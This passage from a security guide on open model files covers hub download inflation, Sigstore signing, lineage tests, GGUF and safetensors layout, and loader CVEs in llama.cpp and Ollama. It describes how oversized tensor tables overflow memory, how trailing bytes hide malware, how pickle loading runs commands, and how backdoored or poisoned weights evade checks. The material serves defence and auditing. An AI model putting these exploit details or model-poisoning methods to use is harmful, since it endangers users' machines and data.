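Download and like counts on a hub's page are quicker to check than a publisher's background, but they may be inflated. The fake Privacy Filter received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in less than 18 hours, and HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made up of a first name, a surname and digits, and 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and digits. Only ten fit neither pattern.

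The counterfeit qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, although it contained no model. Pluto's researchers caution that this is not the number of infected servers. A high count on a malicious repository may be fake, or may partly reflect people the attacker has already deceived. Popularity might be evidence that a file is safe if it meant that many users had examined it, but the counter records only downloads.

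Badges are better evidence if the reader knows what the site checked before awarding them. On Vertex AI, a green tick beside a model's name meant Google had verified that the model would run on the platform. It was unrelated to who owned the model. Saraf and Balassiano found models with this kind of verification whose owners no longer existed on Hugging Face. Even a badge that confirms an owner's identity may be out of date if the site awarded it before the account changed hands.

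A familiar converter's name offers some assurance only if it appears as the owner of the repository. Anyone can put "bartowski" or "Unsloth" in the model's half of the address, just as Mir2k did with "Huihui". It is sensible to prefer an account that has published usable conversions for two years, under the same control, to one that opened yesterday, because that record would take an attacker much longer to fake than a few hundred likes. But the record covers only past files. It offers no protection if someone steals the account, and an honest converter can unknowingly convert a bad model.

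### How model signing works

A digital signature lets a user check who released a file without relying on the hub. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that publishers of open models should sign them with Sigstore, a free system that open-source programmers already use for software. They also want publishers to make verifiable statements about a model's training data.

Signing a model with Sigstore involves five steps:

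1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the file names and hashes into a manifest.
2. The software signs the manifest with a private key. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it.
3. A certificate ties the key to an identity. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. The certificate expires within minutes.
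4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
5. After downloading the model, the user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and whether the identity is the one the user expected.

Sigstore signs a short hash of the content (*Sentry*, 2025). For a large model, nearly all the work is reading the files to compute their hashes.

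Many hubs display a hash for each file, which helps detect a damaged download but doesn't replace a signature. Someone who had taken control of the hub could replace both the file and its hash, and the two would still match. To forge a signature, the intruder would also need the publisher's key or login, which the hub doesn't hold.

Temporary keys also need less protection than keys kept for years, because a key that stops being useful after a few minutes is hardly worth stealing. A thief could still take over the publisher's email account and use it to sign a release. The signature would then appear in the public log, where the publisher could notice it if they were watching.

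The last check in step 5 is easy to neglect. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their fake model, and the signature would have been valid because they did release those files. It would have exposed the fraud only to users who expected OpenAI's identity and saw a different one. Users therefore have to learn each publisher's signing identity from a reliable place, such as the publisher's own website. They need to do this only once per publisher, which is much easier than judging each new file from scratch.

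### What to sign, and who does

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a specification for signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the signature format as a signature over the hashes of the files in a model's folder. Publishers can use Sigstore's temporary keys, but Liu and Tsai note that the specification also supports ordinary keys and certificates from other authorities, which might suit a company that already has its own system for signing software.

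The signature needs to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested a common arrangement in which a publisher signs only some of the files, such as the weights. An attack succeeded by changing templates and settings, which people often edit after signing, so the signature on the weights remained valid. The attack fails when the publisher signs every file and the user's software checks them all at the time of use. A signature on a GGUF file covers its settings and chat template, but a publisher using safetensors must also sign the neighbouring files.

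Nvidia is the clearest example of a publisher that signs its models. By July 2025 it was using the OpenSSF specification to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. Signing an entire release is rare on open hubs, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. Stokel-Walker mentions that Nvidia has since bought Hugging Face, the largest hub. The purchase might encourage signing there, but independent contributors make most GGUF files and would have to adopt signing themselves.

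Few users check signatures either. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that verification during download was still a manual task in the systems it studied, which companies use to run models on groups of servers. One exception is a tool that checks a model's signature before the program that uses the model can start, though somebody still has to label the programs the tool should check. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, includes a version of the tool in one of its products.

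A signature covers a file's exact bytes, so it no longer applies once someone quantises the model. Ordinary software has this problem to a lesser degree. Even if Meta had signed Llama 3.1 8B, its signature would not cover a four-bit version, and whoever converted it would need to sign that version separately. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the same problem for fine-tuned models and for systems that combine a model with adapters and prompt templates from other parties. Each combination may need signatures from several people, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

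For someone with a GGUF file on a laptop, the converter's signature is the one that matters. A converter could also include the hash of the original weights in the signed files. The converter would then be signing a specific claim that others could test, although the hash would not prove that the conversion was faithful.

### What a signature cannot establish

A signature shows who released a file but not whether the file is harmless, which is the usual objection to signing. A dishonest publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. Users may also assume that a signed file is safe.

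Signing addresses substitution, a different and serious problem. If a user knows whose signature to expect, nobody else can replace the file unnoticed, whether by registering an abandoned name, stealing a hub token or breaking into the hub. A signature also makes it hard for a publisher to deny having released a file that later turns out to be malicious. The table compares signing with the simpler precaution of keeping a file's SHA-256 hash from an earlier download the user had reason to trust.

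| What happened | Comparing with an earlier hash | Checking for the expected signer |
|---|---|---|
| A lookalike account offers a fake | No help if the user has never had the real file | Exposes the fake, if the real publisher signs |
| A stranger registers an abandoned name | Exposes a changed file | Exposes a changed file |
| A thief uses a stolen hub token | Exposes a changed file, but so does an honest update | Exposes a changed file unless the thief can also sign |
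| Another owner uploads an exact copy | Confirms that it is the same file | Still confirms the original publisher, if the signature comes with the copy |
| An intruder replaces files on the hub | Exposes a changed file | Exposes a changed file unless the intruder can also sign |
| The real publisher releases a harmful model | No help | No help, but identifies who released it |

Signing is most clearly better than recording a hash when a file is new to the user or the publisher has updated it. The user then has no earlier hash of that file to compare, but a signature can still link it to a known publisher.

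The attacks caught in 2026 are weaker evidence for signing than the table might suggest. The fake Privacy Filter, the counterfeit Qwen2 models and the fake Llama all depended on users who did not check whose account they were downloading from. Such users would probably not have checked a signature either. Even a careful user would have learned little from a missing signature, because most genuine models on open hubs are also unsigned. A missing signature will become a useful warning only when well-known developers and converters sign routinely and programs such as LM Studio and Ollama check signatures automatically.

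## Lineage: from the original weights to the copy on disk

A signature identifies whoever released a file, often only the last of several people who worked on it. One person may have trained Meta's weights further, another may have blended the result with a second model, and a third may have quantised the blend. This chain is the file's lineage. A fault introduced at any point can survive into the copy on disk, and some defences depend on knowing the lineage. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) mentions a backdoor detection method that works less well without the base model's weights.

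### Who changes the weights

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | The weights come into being | The developer | Poisoned training data, or a backdoor planted by an intruder |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on new examples adjusts the weights | Companies, researchers and hobbyists | Poisoned examples, or accidental damage to safeguards |
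| Merging | Software combines the weights of several models | Mostly independent publishers | Faults from any of the parents |
| Safety removal | An edit or more training stops the model refusing requests | Rarely the original developer | Harmful answers, plus any other change the editor makes |
| Quantisation | A program rounds the weights and writes a new file | A converter | Altered weights, a bad chat template or a model that no longer works |
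| Re-upload | Someone publishes a copy, perhaps with new metadata | Any account holder | A lost history, an altered template or hidden bytes |

The order of these steps varies, and some files skip most of them. IBM, for example, uses a public automated process to convert selected Granite models of its own to GGUF, so no outside party converts those files.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two derivations away from the original. Many chains are hard to see, however. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and traced 31,795 chains from the methods that publishers had declared. When their software predicted the missing methods, the number rose to 131,788. Some predictions are probably wrong,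 but the result suggests that many apparently simple merges are part of a longer sequence.

Re-uploads also obscure a file's history. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found that a file of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini in the official Ollama library had two exact copies on Hugging Face under unrelated names. A third upload contained the same tensors in a file with a different hash. Someone comparing the four files might have mistaken them for independent conversions.

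### What a GGUF file records about its origin

A GGUF file begins with metadata, a list of named entries called keys. Several keys describe the model's lineage, and an auditor can look for evidence outside the file to support each one.

| Key | What it should contain | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| `general.name` | The model's name | A comparison with the named model's tensors |
| `general.organization` | The organisation behind the model | That organisation's website or signature |
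| `general.base_model.{id}.name` and `.repo_url` | The name and address of each parent model | A repeated conversion or a statistical test |
| `general.source.url` and `.repo_url` | Where the model came from before conversion | The files at that address |
| `general.quantized_by` | Who quantised the model | The same file in that person's repository |
| `general.license` | The licence | The licences of all the parent models |
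| `general.file_type` | The type of most of the tensors | The list of tensor types in the same file |

According to the GGUF specification in Debian's *gguf.md*, all these keys are optional, so a file with no stated origin is valid. Whoever writes the file also writes the entries, so a stranger can enter Meta as the organisation. The entries are also easy to change later with a standard tool, described in a Debian manual page, that copies a GGUF file with a new name or chat template and removes any key the user chooses.

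Licence entries need particular caution because whoever derives a model may not be free to choose its licence. After filling in missing labels, Ajibode and colleagues judged 36.8% of the licence patterns along chains to be incompatible. The most common problem was a non-commercial licence followed by one that allowed commercial use.

Accurate metadata is still useful because it identifies a specific original to test against, but it rarely gives enough detail to repeat the conversion. GGUF has no standard field for the version of the program that quantised the model, and Liu and Tsai found that only 19 of 198 popular repositories listed the version in their descriptions. The quantising program adds entries about an importance matrix to some files, but whoever converts the model can leave them out, so a file without these entries may still have been made with an importance matrix.

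### How reliable base-model tags are

The base-model tag on a Hugging Face repository is also optional, and the site does not verify it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found the tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%). The other 70.4% include models trained from scratch, which have no base model to declare, so the share of derived models without a tag must be lower than 70.4%.

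A publisher may instead name the base model in the model card, the description on the repository's page. Estimates of how many models have a card differ. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 40% do, whereas *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67%. Different samples or definitions may explain the gap.

When a model has a card, the card often names the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used a simple program to extract model names from the cards for 2,055 test cases, nearly all of them fine-tuned models. The correct base model was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and in those cases it was almost always the first one mentioned. The card is therefore a convenient starting point when the tag is missing. When both are present, agreement between them is weak evidence because the same publisher normally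 writes both.

There is much less evidence about how often a tag is wrong. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had a missing or incorrect entry in at least one critical field. That figure combines blanks with errors across several fields, so it doesn't give an error rate for base-model tags. To measure that rate, researchers need another source for each model's true parent. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) collected 15 models whose parentage the responsible organisations had documented elsewhere. That is enough to try out a testing tool but far too few to estimate the whole site's error rate.

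### Hashing the tensors separately

The hash of a whole GGUF file changes even if someone only corrects a spelling mistake in the model's name. The llama.cpp project therefore provides a tool, *llama-gguf-hash*, that ignores the metadata and hashes the tensors, individually and together. If two files have the same tensor hashes but different full-file hashes, their weights are the same and the difference is elsewhere, perhaps in the chat template. If only some tensor hashes differ, they show the auditor which layers to investigate.

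By default, the tool uses a fast hash meant to catch accidental errors. An auditor should choose SHA-256 instead, which also exposes deliberate changes. The tool can also save its results in a manifest for later checks. Debian's May 2026 manual, *llama-gguf-hash* (2026), still lists this option.

Two files can hold the same tensors in a different order. Patodiya at first hashed the tensors in file order, which made every rebuilt copy appear to differ from the original. Comparing each tensor's type, shape and bytes, regardless of its position, eliminated these false mismatches.

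Model files with the same weights can behave differently if their chat templates differ. Patodiya tested two conversions of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B that had no chat template, so the runtime used a generic one. They solved five and six of 15 short programming tasks. With the correct template and the same weights, they solved 13 and 15.

### Repeating the conversion

If a file's tensors match those of another conversion, the two files have the same weights, but both could be unfaithful to the developer's release. To test that, an auditor can repeat the conversion:

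1. Download the official weights, at the commit the converter used if that is known.
2. Convert them to a 16-bit GGUF file with the same version of the conversion script.
3. Obtain the converter's importance matrix, if there was one.
4. Quantise the file with the same version of llama.cpp, the same matrix and the same type for each tensor.
5. Compare the result with the suspect file, tensor by tensor.

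Patodiya did this for five files from the official Ollama library that could not solve any of 164 programming tasks. All 434 tensors matched in each of four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The fifth file, Phi-3.5-mini, matched only after Patodiya set 32 of its 197 tensors to a lower precision than current versions of llama.cpp use. The files were uncorrupted and faithfully converted, but quantisation without an importance matrix had made the models useless. Adding one at least partly repaired four of the five.

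An earlier version of the same study wrongly described the files as defective conversions because it compared them with bartowski's versions, which did use an importance matrix. An auditor who compares a suspect file with whatever other conversion is available could easily make the same mistake.

An exact match is strong evidence of a faithful conversion, but a mismatch is only weak evidence of tampering, because legitimate conversions can also produce mismatches.

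Converters often adjust the precision of individual tensors, so a standard recipe may not reproduce a published file. When Liu and Tsai used the standard Q4_K_M recipe on a three-billion-weight Granite model, 263 of the 363 tensors matched the published file. All 363 matched once they copied each tensor's type from the published file's header. An auditor can always copy these types because a GGUF file has to list them.

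Another cause is how processors round numbers. The quantising program looks for the scale that gives each block of weights the smallest error. Some compilers combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds the result once instead of twice. When two scales give almost the same error, that tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and therefore the numbers it stores.

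Liu and Tsai quantised the same model on an Apple computer and an x86 PC with llama.cpp's default settings. Each machine produced the same file every time, but the two machines' files differed for three of the four quantisation types tested. Switching off the combined operation made all four types match. In the Q4_K_M version, switching it off changed about 0.22% of the weights and had no measurable effect on quality. As of September 2026, the llama.cpp project had not yet decided on a proposal to make conversions agree in this way.

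The importance matrix causes a larger problem. Liu and Tsai recomputed a matrix from the same sample text and model, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published one. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. An auditor therefore needs the converter's own matrix, not just the sample text.

Some older files may be impossible to reproduce because an earlier release of llama.cpp adapted its quantising code to the processor of the machine it was built on. For a Qwen2.5-7B file made with that release, the best of six attempts matched only 170 of 339 tensors. The mismatch isn't evidence of tampering, but it leaves the file's history unproven. A near match doesn't prove the history either, because Liu and Tsai found that a carefully chosen edit can look like ordinary rounding.

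Even a perfect match does not show that the original weights are safe. They may contain malicious behaviour that appears only after quantisation, as *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated for GGUF.

### Testing for a shared ancestor

Repeating the conversion doesn't help if someone fine-tuned the model before the conversion and kept the fine-tuned weights private. A statistical test can still show whether the file descends from a known model. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained independently have unrelated weights even if they have the same design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the parent model is still recognisable.

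Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads weights from the same positions in two models and computes how closely they agree. The score is close to 1 for nearly identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A four-bit GGUF version of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with three other comparisons, such as how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and checks a file against 37 base models. It doesn't need a graphics card or a complete download. For the Mistral file, it read 149 MB of 4.4 GB.

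In a test on 13 derived models, the tool picked the correct parent every time. It also raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between models from different families, but the sample was small. Even if the comparisons had been independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. Many of them reused the same few models, so the true rate could be higher still. None of the scored models was a quantised copy, so the error rate for GGUF files is less certain.

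A more serious limitation for someone auditing GGUF files is that, at four bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. The tool can still identify the base model, but it can't distinguish a plain quantised copy from one that somebody has trained a little further, perhaps on poisoned examples.

Merged models are fairly easy to trace because merging is mostly a weighted average of the parents' parameters. Bin Adil and Aamir estimated that Monarch-7B's three parents contributed 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%, close to the 36%, 34% and 30% its maker had published. The user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the list for another model omitted the true parent, the tool attributed that model to several more distant ancestors instead.

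*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test that requires both models' weights and calculates how unlikely their similarity would be if the models were unrelated. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. It can also find which parts two models share, even when their designs differ. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compares mathematical summaries of the weight matrices instead of the individual weights.

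*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how well evidence of lineage survives later changes to a model, using descendants of the small model GPT-2. On a scale where unrelated models score near 0, quantised copies and models with adapters scored at least 0.996. Fine-tuned models and models with some weights removed scored at least 0.855. Distilled models scored about 0.002 because they inherit none of the original model's weights, so a test of weights can't rule out distillation.

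Some tests use only a model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a range of prompts to the suspect, the supposed parent and a set of unrelated control models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more often than expected from the controls. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses the probabilities that models assign to given answers and tries to work out which model came first. These methods matter most for models that run on someone else's server, since an auditor with a GGUF file already has the weights.

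A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before they saw that unrelated pairs of models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. That range made the figure look more suspicious, but a statistical test can support a claim of descent without proving it.

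### Example: a file with no record

Suppose an auditor finds a GGUF file on a laptop and nobody remembers where it came from. Its metadata includes the name Qwen2.5-Coder-3B but doesn't identify the converter, and the auditor can't find another file with the same SHA-256 hash. The auditor downloads a public conversion of that model at the same quantisation setting, hashes the tensors in both files, and finds that all 434 match.

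The two files have the same weights, since a match like this can't be a coincidence. A warning about the weights in the public conversion would therefore also apply to the laptop's copy, although a search for the public file's full hash would have missed that copy. If the auditor can also reproduce the public conversion from Qwen's official weights, they have traced the weights back to the developer.

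The difference must lie outside the tensors' contents, so the auditor next compares the metadata key by key. A metadata difference may be trivial. The Qwen files that Patodiya rebuilt differed from the Ollama versions in their names, licence entries, default sampling settings and two tokenizer flags, yet each pair gave identical answers to all 15 test tasks. A different chat template would be much more worrying. If the metadata match too, the auditor should keep looking, because the tensors may simply be in a different order, or one file may contain extra bytes like those that hid the Windows trojan found in November 2026.

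The comparison can't show who made the laptop's copy or where its user downloaded it. Someone may have edited the public file's metadata, or independently repeated the conversion and obtained the same tensors. The comparison also can't show that the weights are harmless. If the auditor can't explain the difference, replacing the file with the public conversion probably takes less work than investigating further, but the old file's hash is worth keeping in case the same copy turns up on another machine.

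## Format: what a program does when it opens a model file

An auditor checking a GGUF file for extra bytes has to know where the model's data should end. A runtime needs much the same information to load the model, and reads it from counts, lengths and positions near the start of the file. Whoever wrote the file chose those numbers, and a runtime that relies on a false one may crash, leak private data or run an attacker's instructions before the user types anything.

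### A GGUF file from the first byte to the last

The ggml specification puts the parts of a file in a fixed order:

| Part | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number | 4 bytes | The letters GGUF, which identify the format |
| Version | 4 bytes | The version of the format, currently 3 |
| Tensor count | 8 bytes | How many tensors the file holds |
| Metadata count | 8 bytes | How many metadata entries follow |
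| Metadata | Varies | Settings, tokenizer, chat template and any details of origin |
| Tensor table | Varies | The name, dimensions, number type and offset of each tensor |
| Padding | Usually 0 to 31 bytes | Zeros |
| Tensor data | Nearly all of the file | The weights |

The first four parts always take up 24 bytes. The entries after them vary in length, so a program has to read each one to find where the next begins. An entry that names the model "Qwen", for example, takes 36 bytes: 8 for the length of the key, 12 for the key `general.name`, 4 for the type of value, 8 for the length of the name and 4 for the name itself. If one of those lengths is wrong, the program starts reading the next entry in the wrong place.

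A tensor's offset is its position, counted from the start of the tensor data. Each offset must be a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 unless the metadata sets another value. Zeros fill any gap before the next tensor. The table doesn't include a tensor's size in bytes, so the runtime calculates it from the dimensions and the number type. For example, a 64 by 32 matrix of 16-bit weights takes 64 × 32 × 2 = 4,096 bytes.

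The layout has no checksum, so a runtime can't check from the file alone whether the weights are the ones the converter wrote. This is one reason to keep a hash somewhere else.

### How a wrong size causes a memory error

Before a program copies data from a file, it reserves a block of memory to hold the data. Programs written in C or C++, including llama.cpp, don't automatically check that they stay inside that block. If the program calculates the block's size wrongly, it may read or write memory that belongs to something else.

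Suppose a program stored the total size of all the tensors in a single byte, which can hold values from 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 after that. The file lists two tensors, of 200 and 100 bytes. The total should be 300, but the program gets 300 − 256 = 44 and reserves only that many bytes. According to the table, the second tensor starts at offset 200, which is 156 bytes past the end of the reserved block.

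If the program reads from there, it gets whatever is in that part of memory, perhaps a password. If it writes there, it overwrites data that other parts of the program depend on. This usually crashes the program, but an attacker who has prepared the file carefully may be able to make the program run instructions of their choice.

Real programs normally store the total in eight bytes, so it wraps around to zero only at 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion bytes. No genuine model is nearly that large, but an attacker can reach that total by writing enormous dimensions in the tensor table, even if the tensors themselves don't exist.

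The same mistake can occur wherever a program does arithmetic on numbers from a file. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found that an early version of llama.cpp multiplied the tensor count by 88, the number of bytes needed for each table entry, without checking whether the result was too large. Talos also reported that an overflow could occur when the program added one to the length of a piece of text.

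### Flaws in llama.cpp

CVE-2025-53630 is a real example of the mileage-counter error. (A CVE is a numbered public record of a security flaw.) According to llama.cpp's advisory, *GHSA-vgg9-87g3-85w8*, the loader added up the padded sizes of all the tensors without checking whether the total had started again from zero. In the demonstration file, two tensors together exceeded the limit by 1,024 bytes, so the loader reserved only 1,024 bytes for both. A test program then crashed when it tried to read the second tensor.

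OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 8.9 out of 10 and lists affected builds up to b5853 (llama.cpp gives newer builds higher numbers). The developers fixed the flaw in July 2025 but missed part of it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a similar overflow in the same source file that bypassed the earlier fix. The loader again reserved too little memory, and at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data could be written past the end. Anyone who had updated in July 2025 but not since was still exposed when this second record appeared in March 2026, eight months after the first.

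OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) describes another such flaw, an overflow in the code that loads a model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes an error in calculating a single tensor's size, which could give 4 MB when the true size was in exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

| Flaw | What llama.cpp got wrong | Safe from |
|---|---|---|
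| CVE-2025-49847 | The length of a token in the vocabulary | b5662 |
| CVE-2025-53630 | The total size of the tensors | The first build after b5853 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | The size of one tensor | b7824 |
| CVE-2026-27940 | A size that the 2025 fix had overlooked | b8146 |

None of these records mentions an attack on real users. Using a memory error to run code takes much more skill than using one to crash a program, and Lutra Security's entry lists code execution only as a potential result. Still, the pattern suggests that more such flaws will turn up, because the loader does a lot of arithmetic on numbers that a stranger may have written.

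Some new reports need careful reading. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a public security mailing list on 15 May, lists six further weaknesses in programs that read GGUF files. An AI agent from Nous Research found them in an automated audit, and the advisory came out the same day. Its timeline doesn't mention any contact with llama.cpp's developers.

The advisory rates one weakness critical. llama.cpp checks that the alignment is a power of two but sets no upper limit, so a huge value can make the program jump far past the end of the file. On 32-bit systems the calculation can also overflow. The advisory warns of leaked memory, but the demonstration shows only the jump past the end, so the rating seems high for the evidence. Two of the three medium-rated weaknesses are in code that already has a partial safeguard.

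The main C++ reader rejects a tensor with more than four dimensions, but the Python reader had no such limit. A false dimension count could make it try to read about 32 GB and exhaust the computer's memory. People use the Python reader to inspect and convert models, so a bad file could crash the tool an auditor is using to examine it. It is safer to open an unknown file in a restricted environment, such as a container without network access or passwords.

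### A leak in Ollama

Ollama had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-7482. Cyera, the security company that discovered it, explains in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the error was in the code that quantises a model from an uploaded GGUF file. An attacker could upload a file whose tensor table specified far more data than the file contained. Ollama would read past the end of the file's data into unrelated memory and write what it read into the new model. The attacker could then use Ollama's model-publishing feature to send that model to their own server.

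The stolen memory might include other users' prompts, the instructions a company had given its models, and keys to other services. The attacker needed no password, only a network connection to the Ollama server. Cyera counted about 300,000 servers exposed on the public internet. The fix makes Ollama compare the number of weights in each tensor with the data present before quantising.

How exposed an ordinary laptop was depends on whether Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, and the accounts disagree. Cyera writes that it does. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* states that default installations accept connections only from the same machine, which would put most laptops out of an outsider's reach. Red Hat still rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10. An auditor can settle the question by checking the setting on each machine.

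In this attack, the attacker sends the malicious model file to the victim's server, so it wouldn't appear in a list of models that staff had downloaded. An auditor could instead spot the risk from a list of the Ollama versions in use.

### Risk depends on both the file and the runtime

A GGUF file built to exploit CVE-2026-27940 endangers a laptop running llama.cpp build b8100 but not one running b8146, although the file's hash is the same on both. An auditor can therefore judge a file only for particular versions of particular programs, and needs to know which runtime version opens each file as well as the file's hash.

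LM Studio has its own version number, so the auditor has to find out which build of llama.cpp it contains. A machine may also have several runtimes, each with its own copy of the loading code, so updating llama.cpp, for example, would not have fixed Ollama's quantising flaw.

Updating the runtime usually deserves priority over searching for malicious files. An update that fixes a flaw protects against every file that exploits it, including files nobody has found yet, while deleting a file removes only that copy. An organisation that knows which runtime versions its machines use can also find the affected machines when a new flaw becomes public, without opening any model files.

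### Checking for bytes that no runtime reads

A fully updated runtime will load a GGUF file with extra data at the end without warning. Düzgün explains that runtimes read only the ranges listed in the tensor table. The extra data does nothing by itself, but another program can extract and run it, as the attacker behind the Mir2k files intended.

An auditor can detect such data by working out where the last tensor ends:

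end of data = start of tensor data + the largest value of (offset + size)

The auditor then compares the result with the length of the file. Take a tiny file with an alignment of 32, whose tensor table ends at byte 1,000. The next multiple of 32 is 1,024, so the tensor data starts there. The file has three tensors:

| Tensor | Size in bytes | Offset | Offset + size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4,096 weights, in groups of 32 that take 18 bytes each | 128 × 18 = 2,304 | 0 | 2,304 |
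| B: 1,000 numbers of 2 bytes | 2,000 | 2,304 | 4,304 |
| C: 25 numbers of 4 bytes | 100 | 4,320 | 4,420 |

Tensor C starts at 4,320 instead of 4,304 because 4,304 is not a multiple of 32. The largest value in the last column is 4,420, so the data ends at 1,024 + 4,420 = 5,444.

A file of 5,444 bytes contains no extra data. llama.cpp also counts padding after the final tensor, which rounds the total up to the next multiple of 32, or 5,472 bytes. A file of that length is also normal if its last 28 bytes are all zeros. A file of 1,005,472 bytes would contain a million bytes that no runtime reads. If the file is shorter than 5,444 bytes, the download was probably incomplete.

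The calculation uses the largest value rather than the value in the table's last row, because a file's author could list the tensors in any order and some programs might still accept the file. It also has to use the alignment given in the file's metadata. A large model may be split into several numbered files, each of which needs a separate check.

This check is reliable because hidden data makes the file longer even when it is compressed or disguised. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for hidden data without running the model and can write a clean copy with the same weights. The copy will have a new SHA-256 hash but the same tensor hashes.

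A file that passes may still have data hidden elsewhere. llama.cpp's loader expects each tensor to start where the padding after the previous one ends, so it refuses files with large gaps between tensors. But the specification lets publishers invent their own metadata keys, which can hold almost any data, and Düzgün mentions a 2021 study called EvilModel that hid malware in the weights. An auditor should at least check the list of keys for unfamiliar or unusually long ones.

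### Why safetensors refuses such a file

The safetensors format requires the same comparison. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header itself and then the weights. The header lists each tensor's type, shape, and start and end positions.

According to its source code, the safetensors library sorts the tensors by position when a program opens a file, then checks that the first starts at zero and that each of the others starts exactly where the one before it ended. It calculates each tensor's size from its shape and type, stopping with an error if the multiplication overflows, and checks that the size matches the listed positions. Finally, it checks that the lengths of the first eight bytes, the header and the tensors add up to the length of the file.

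A file with a 200-byte header and 6,000 bytes of tensors has to be 8 + 200 + 6,000 = 6,208 bytes long. If it has 6,209 bytes, the library will not load it.

The library did not always do this. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining it. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that anyone could append data to a file and the library would still accept it. They worried more about polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once, than about hidden malware. Two programs might open the same polyglot and load different models. According to its current documentation on docs.rs, the library allows no holes in the data in order to prevent polyglots.

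The rule protects users only if their program enforces it. Dahlgren and colleagues warned that different programs for reading safetensors might interpret the same file differently, partly because the format's description left too much unspecified. The GGUF layout would allow llama.cpp to adopt a similar rule, since its loader already calculates where the data ends.

### How loading a pickle runs code

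GGUF and safetensors files contain data, so an attacker who wants to run code through the weights file itself has to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Loading a pickle file carries out the instructions in it, so the attacker doesn't need a bug.

To rebuild a tensor, the instructions typically tell Python to:

1. find a function by name, such as one in PyTorch that creates tensors
2. collect the values the function needs, such as the tensor's shape
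3. call the function with those values
4. put the result into the model

An attacker can use the same steps to call a function that runs a command on the computer. Python cannot detect that this function has nothing to do with rebuilding a model. The command runs while the file is loading, so checking the model afterwards is too late.

Converting the file to a safer format can be dangerous for the same reason. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code. The risk is to whoever converts the file, not to people who use only the converted version.

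Pickle is less common among new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and had over 1,000 downloads a month. Only 9.3% contained pickle files, compared with the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 among popular repositories of any age. The gap suggests that publishers are moving away from pickle while people keep using older models. But the most popular pickle model in the newer group, from OpenAI, still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

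### Restricted loading

PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6. The loader allows only a short list of functions that ordinary PyTorch models need, and it stops if a file uses any other. This blocks the obvious attack, but it also blocks some legitimate models. When Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would reject. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

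Makers of other libraries often respond by switching the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does this because its models use functions that are not on PyTorch's list. One of these models, which finds names in English text, has over a million downloads. Everyone who loads it through flair does so without the protection, and few of them are likely to know this.

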